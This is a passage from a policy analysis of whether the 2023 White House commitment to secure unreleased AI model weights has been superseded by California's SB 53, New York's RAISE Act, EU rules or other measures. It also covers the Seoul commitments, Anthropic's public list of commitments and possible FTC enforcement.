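| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
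| New York's RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | The same, if the model has a connection to the state | The public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity, with specific protections listed in the code | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible from August 2026 |

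### The federal order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about three months after the first companies made their promise. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of very large models had to tell the Commerce Department who possessed the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. But the order set no minimum for those measures, so a company with weak security could comply by reporting it accurately. The reporting threshold was so high that few, if any, models on sale at the time had reached it.

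In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the duty to report but not the promise, which predated the order.

There is reason to doubt that the order had already ended the promise, even though it was a binding federal rule about the same weights. Nobody behaved as if it had, and Apple signed the commitments nine months after the order. The order also required companies to report on their security, which is quite different from requiring them to provide it. If the order did end the promise, it is unclear whether revoking the order brought the promise back, because the clause says only how the promise ends.

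### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law was the first in any state to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models. Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

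California therefore enforces whatever security plan the company has written for itself. If a framework requires a second employee to approve every request to copy weights, and managers let engineers skip the approval, the attorney general can sue even if nobody has stolen anything. The attorney general has little to enforce if the framework says only that the company restricts access appropriately. The White House promise was vague too, and SB 53 may encourage vagueness, because a precise plan gives a company more ways to break the law. The penalty is modest, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to have this duty, although several violations could add up.

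Companies may redact the framework to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then compare a company's conduct with its complete plan without that plan being exposed to thieves.

The duty to report thefts is much narrower. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if someone steals weights or gains unauthorized access to them, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and secretly ran it in its own country, the company would not have to tell the state. An earlier version of New York's bill, posted on the State Senate's website, was broader because it counted theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft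 provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York's final law uses California's narrower definition but gives companies only 72 hours to report.

SB 53 may do more to expose weak security through employees. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the law, which includes ignoring its own framework. William Saunders said that hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could bypass the controls on weights. Someone in such a job who discovered a similar problem could report it with this protection if their company's framework promised otherwise. Engineers with other duties would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

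Neither state defined "unreleased", so the dispute over what the word means now applies to the laws too. Both statutes use "deploy" for making a model available to customers, which suggests that "unreleased" refers to something else, probably weights that nobody has published. But both also require a developer to state a model's "release date" when deploying it, and there "release" clearly means the launch.

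New York's law could become more demanding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies will have to describe in detail how they "handle" each subject, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, including one that requires companies to send it their frameworks. The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

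In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic says this document covers how it protects model weights, and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary safety policy. California can seek a penalty if Anthropic doesn't protect weights as the framework describes, while no government could fine it simply for breaking the 2023 promise.

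### Europe

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is no clearer than the promise's "appropriately secure", but the EU has a code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can sign and use to show that they comply.

The code's chapter on safety and security is far more specific than the White House text. Each signatory must set a goal that identifies the attackers its protections should stop, including insiders. The code's list of protections includes:

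- a register of every device and location where the company stores weights
- encryption of weights in storage and in transit
- access only for authorized people, with regular reviews of their permissions
- background checks on people who could get access
- security reviews by outsiders.

A company can use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

The code also answers two questions that the promise left open. Companies must keep the protections in place until they publish the weights for download or securely delete them, even after launching a commercial service. They must also report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights out of their systems, normally within five days. The code treats these breaches separately from deaths and injuries. The chapter exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief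 would gain little from it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

The public will see little of the evidence. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that companies make their European disclosures privately to a government agency, while their California disclosures are public but less detailed. The European method is better in principle for checking weight security, provided the regulator has enough skilled staff.

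### Could a federal law remove the state ones?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration wants a single national standard. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to that standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need a court or Congress to do that.

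Members of Congress have drafted bills that would go further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a proposal that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

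By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

If Congress overrode the state laws without adding its own requirement on weights, American law would no longer require any developer to publish a plan for protecting them. If Congress did add a requirement, that law would be the most obvious candidate yet for the regulation the companies had in mind.

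### Has the clause ended the promise?

A company that wanted to treat the promise as finished would probably cite SB 53, which is in force, carries penalties, and covers theft of unreleased weights by insiders and outsiders. Under the promise's end clause, regulations need only cover "substantially" the same issues, and the clause doesn't say they must be federal. While promoting the bill, Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", but it was referring generally to companies' commitments on safety testing and security protocols and didn't name the White House document.

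The July 2023 text suggests that the White House was thinking of national rules. In the introduction, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The evidence for this is weaker for the eight companies that signed in September, because their version has no introduction.

SB 53 also leaves out much of what the companies promised. It doesn't require them to run a program that detects insider threats or to limit access to people who need it for their jobs. A company could close its insider-threat program, delete it from its framework, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and still comply with this part of California's law. It would be breaking the White House promise, if that promise is still in force.

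SB 53 doesn't cover every signatory. A company with less than $500 million in annual revenue has no duty under the law to publish a plan for protecting its weights, and neither does one that never trains a model above the threshold. Palantir, which says foundation models are not a core part of its business, may well be in the second group. It would be strange for the law to release companies from their promise when it doesn't apply to them.

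The answer also depends on whether the eight promises end together. The clause refers to "these voluntary commitments" as a group. No law yet requires companies to use AI against climate change or to prioritize research on bias, so if the promises end together, all eight are still in force and may remain so indefinitely. If each can end separately, the promise on weights is one of the most likely to have ended.

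On balance, SB 53 hasn't ended the promise, because a company can comply with the law while abandoning two of the duties it accepted in 2023. The EU rules match the promise more closely, and the case that it has ended is strongest for the large developers they cover. For those companies, whether the promise still holds makes little practical difference to security, since European law now requires at least as much. It matters more for smaller signatories, because the promise may be their only specific public duty on weights.

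### The same promise in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had signed the White House commitments, including all seven from July 2023. The Seoul text repeats the promise in almost the same words as the White House heading, committing companies to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for proprietary and unreleased weights.

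Seven of the 16 had never made the promise at the White House: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The promise therefore extended to some of American developers' competitors, including one in China, whose spies had worried US officials.

The Seoul text repeats only the heading of the White House promise and omits the three sentences on access, insiders and secure storage, so it is easier to keep. But it has no clause that ends the commitment when regulations arrive. A July signatory that considers its White House promise finished still has the vaguer one it made in Seoul.

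### The list on Anthropic's website

Anthropic keeps a public list of its voluntary commitments, which makes them easier to track than those of most signatories. The list included the White House commitments in November 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), but they disappeared from it around the start of March 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. It looked like a retreat because Trump had revoked Biden's AI order only weeks earlier.

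Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the deletion was unintentional and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments", he wrote, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The list Anthropic published in August 2025 supports his account, since the commitments were back in fourth place.

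It is harder to tell what Anthropic thinks now. Its July 2026 page still describes how it is working towards its voluntary commitments, and labels each subject with the related ones. None of the labels refers to the 2023 promise, but the 2024 and 2025 versions didn't use such a label either, even though their lists included the promise, so the missing label proves nothing. Clark's reply and the August 2025 list show that Anthropic didn't think the revocation of Biden's order had ended its promise. Both came before SB 53 became law in California, so they don't show whether Anthropic thinks that law has ended it.

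Anthropic has changed some of the wording about security on its web page. The section headed "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" in 2024 was called "Cybersecurity Safeguards" by July 2026. The 2024 version also mentioned nation-states among the attackers Anthropic considered, while later versions refer only to "sophisticated threat actors". These edits don't mean that the company has changed its controls, and it described its defenses against insiders in much more detail elsewhere.

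The 2024 page stated that two-party controls protected Anthropic's models six weeks before the academic scorecard's cutoff, so the scorers could reasonably have given Anthropic the mark for restricting access.

Other signatories have revealed less. People of Color in Tech wrote that several technology companies had confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments were unchanged. Amazon told the Brennan Center something similar in January 2025. Those assurances are almost two years old. No signatory appears to have announced that it considers the promise over, but a company that had dropped it would have little reason to say so.

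### Could breaking the promise count as deception?

To treat a broken promise as deceptive under its long-standing policy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was important enough to affect their decisions, such as whether to buy a product. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

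A case about weights would be difficult because the agency would have to prove a breach of loosely worded duties, show that the promise was still in force, and explain why customers cared. People who pay for a chatbot may worry about the privacy of their conversations, but a thief can copy a model without seeing any of them. A business that builds products on the model might have more reason to care, because criminals could use a stolen copy to practice attacks on those products.

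A specific claim about a control would be easier to test. If a company told customers that a second person approves all access to its weights, investigators could check the company's records to see whether engineers could get in without approval. Companies that describe their security therefore face more legal risk than those that say nothing. SB 53 partly corrects this imbalance by requiring large developers to publish a framework. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. California doesn't need to show that a consumer relied on the statement.

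Even if the FTC won, the first result might be an order to change the company's practices rather than a fine. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled without paying a penalty. Facebook was penalized $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

The FTC is using its consumer protection powers to investigate two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither report indicates that the inquiry concerns the White House promise.
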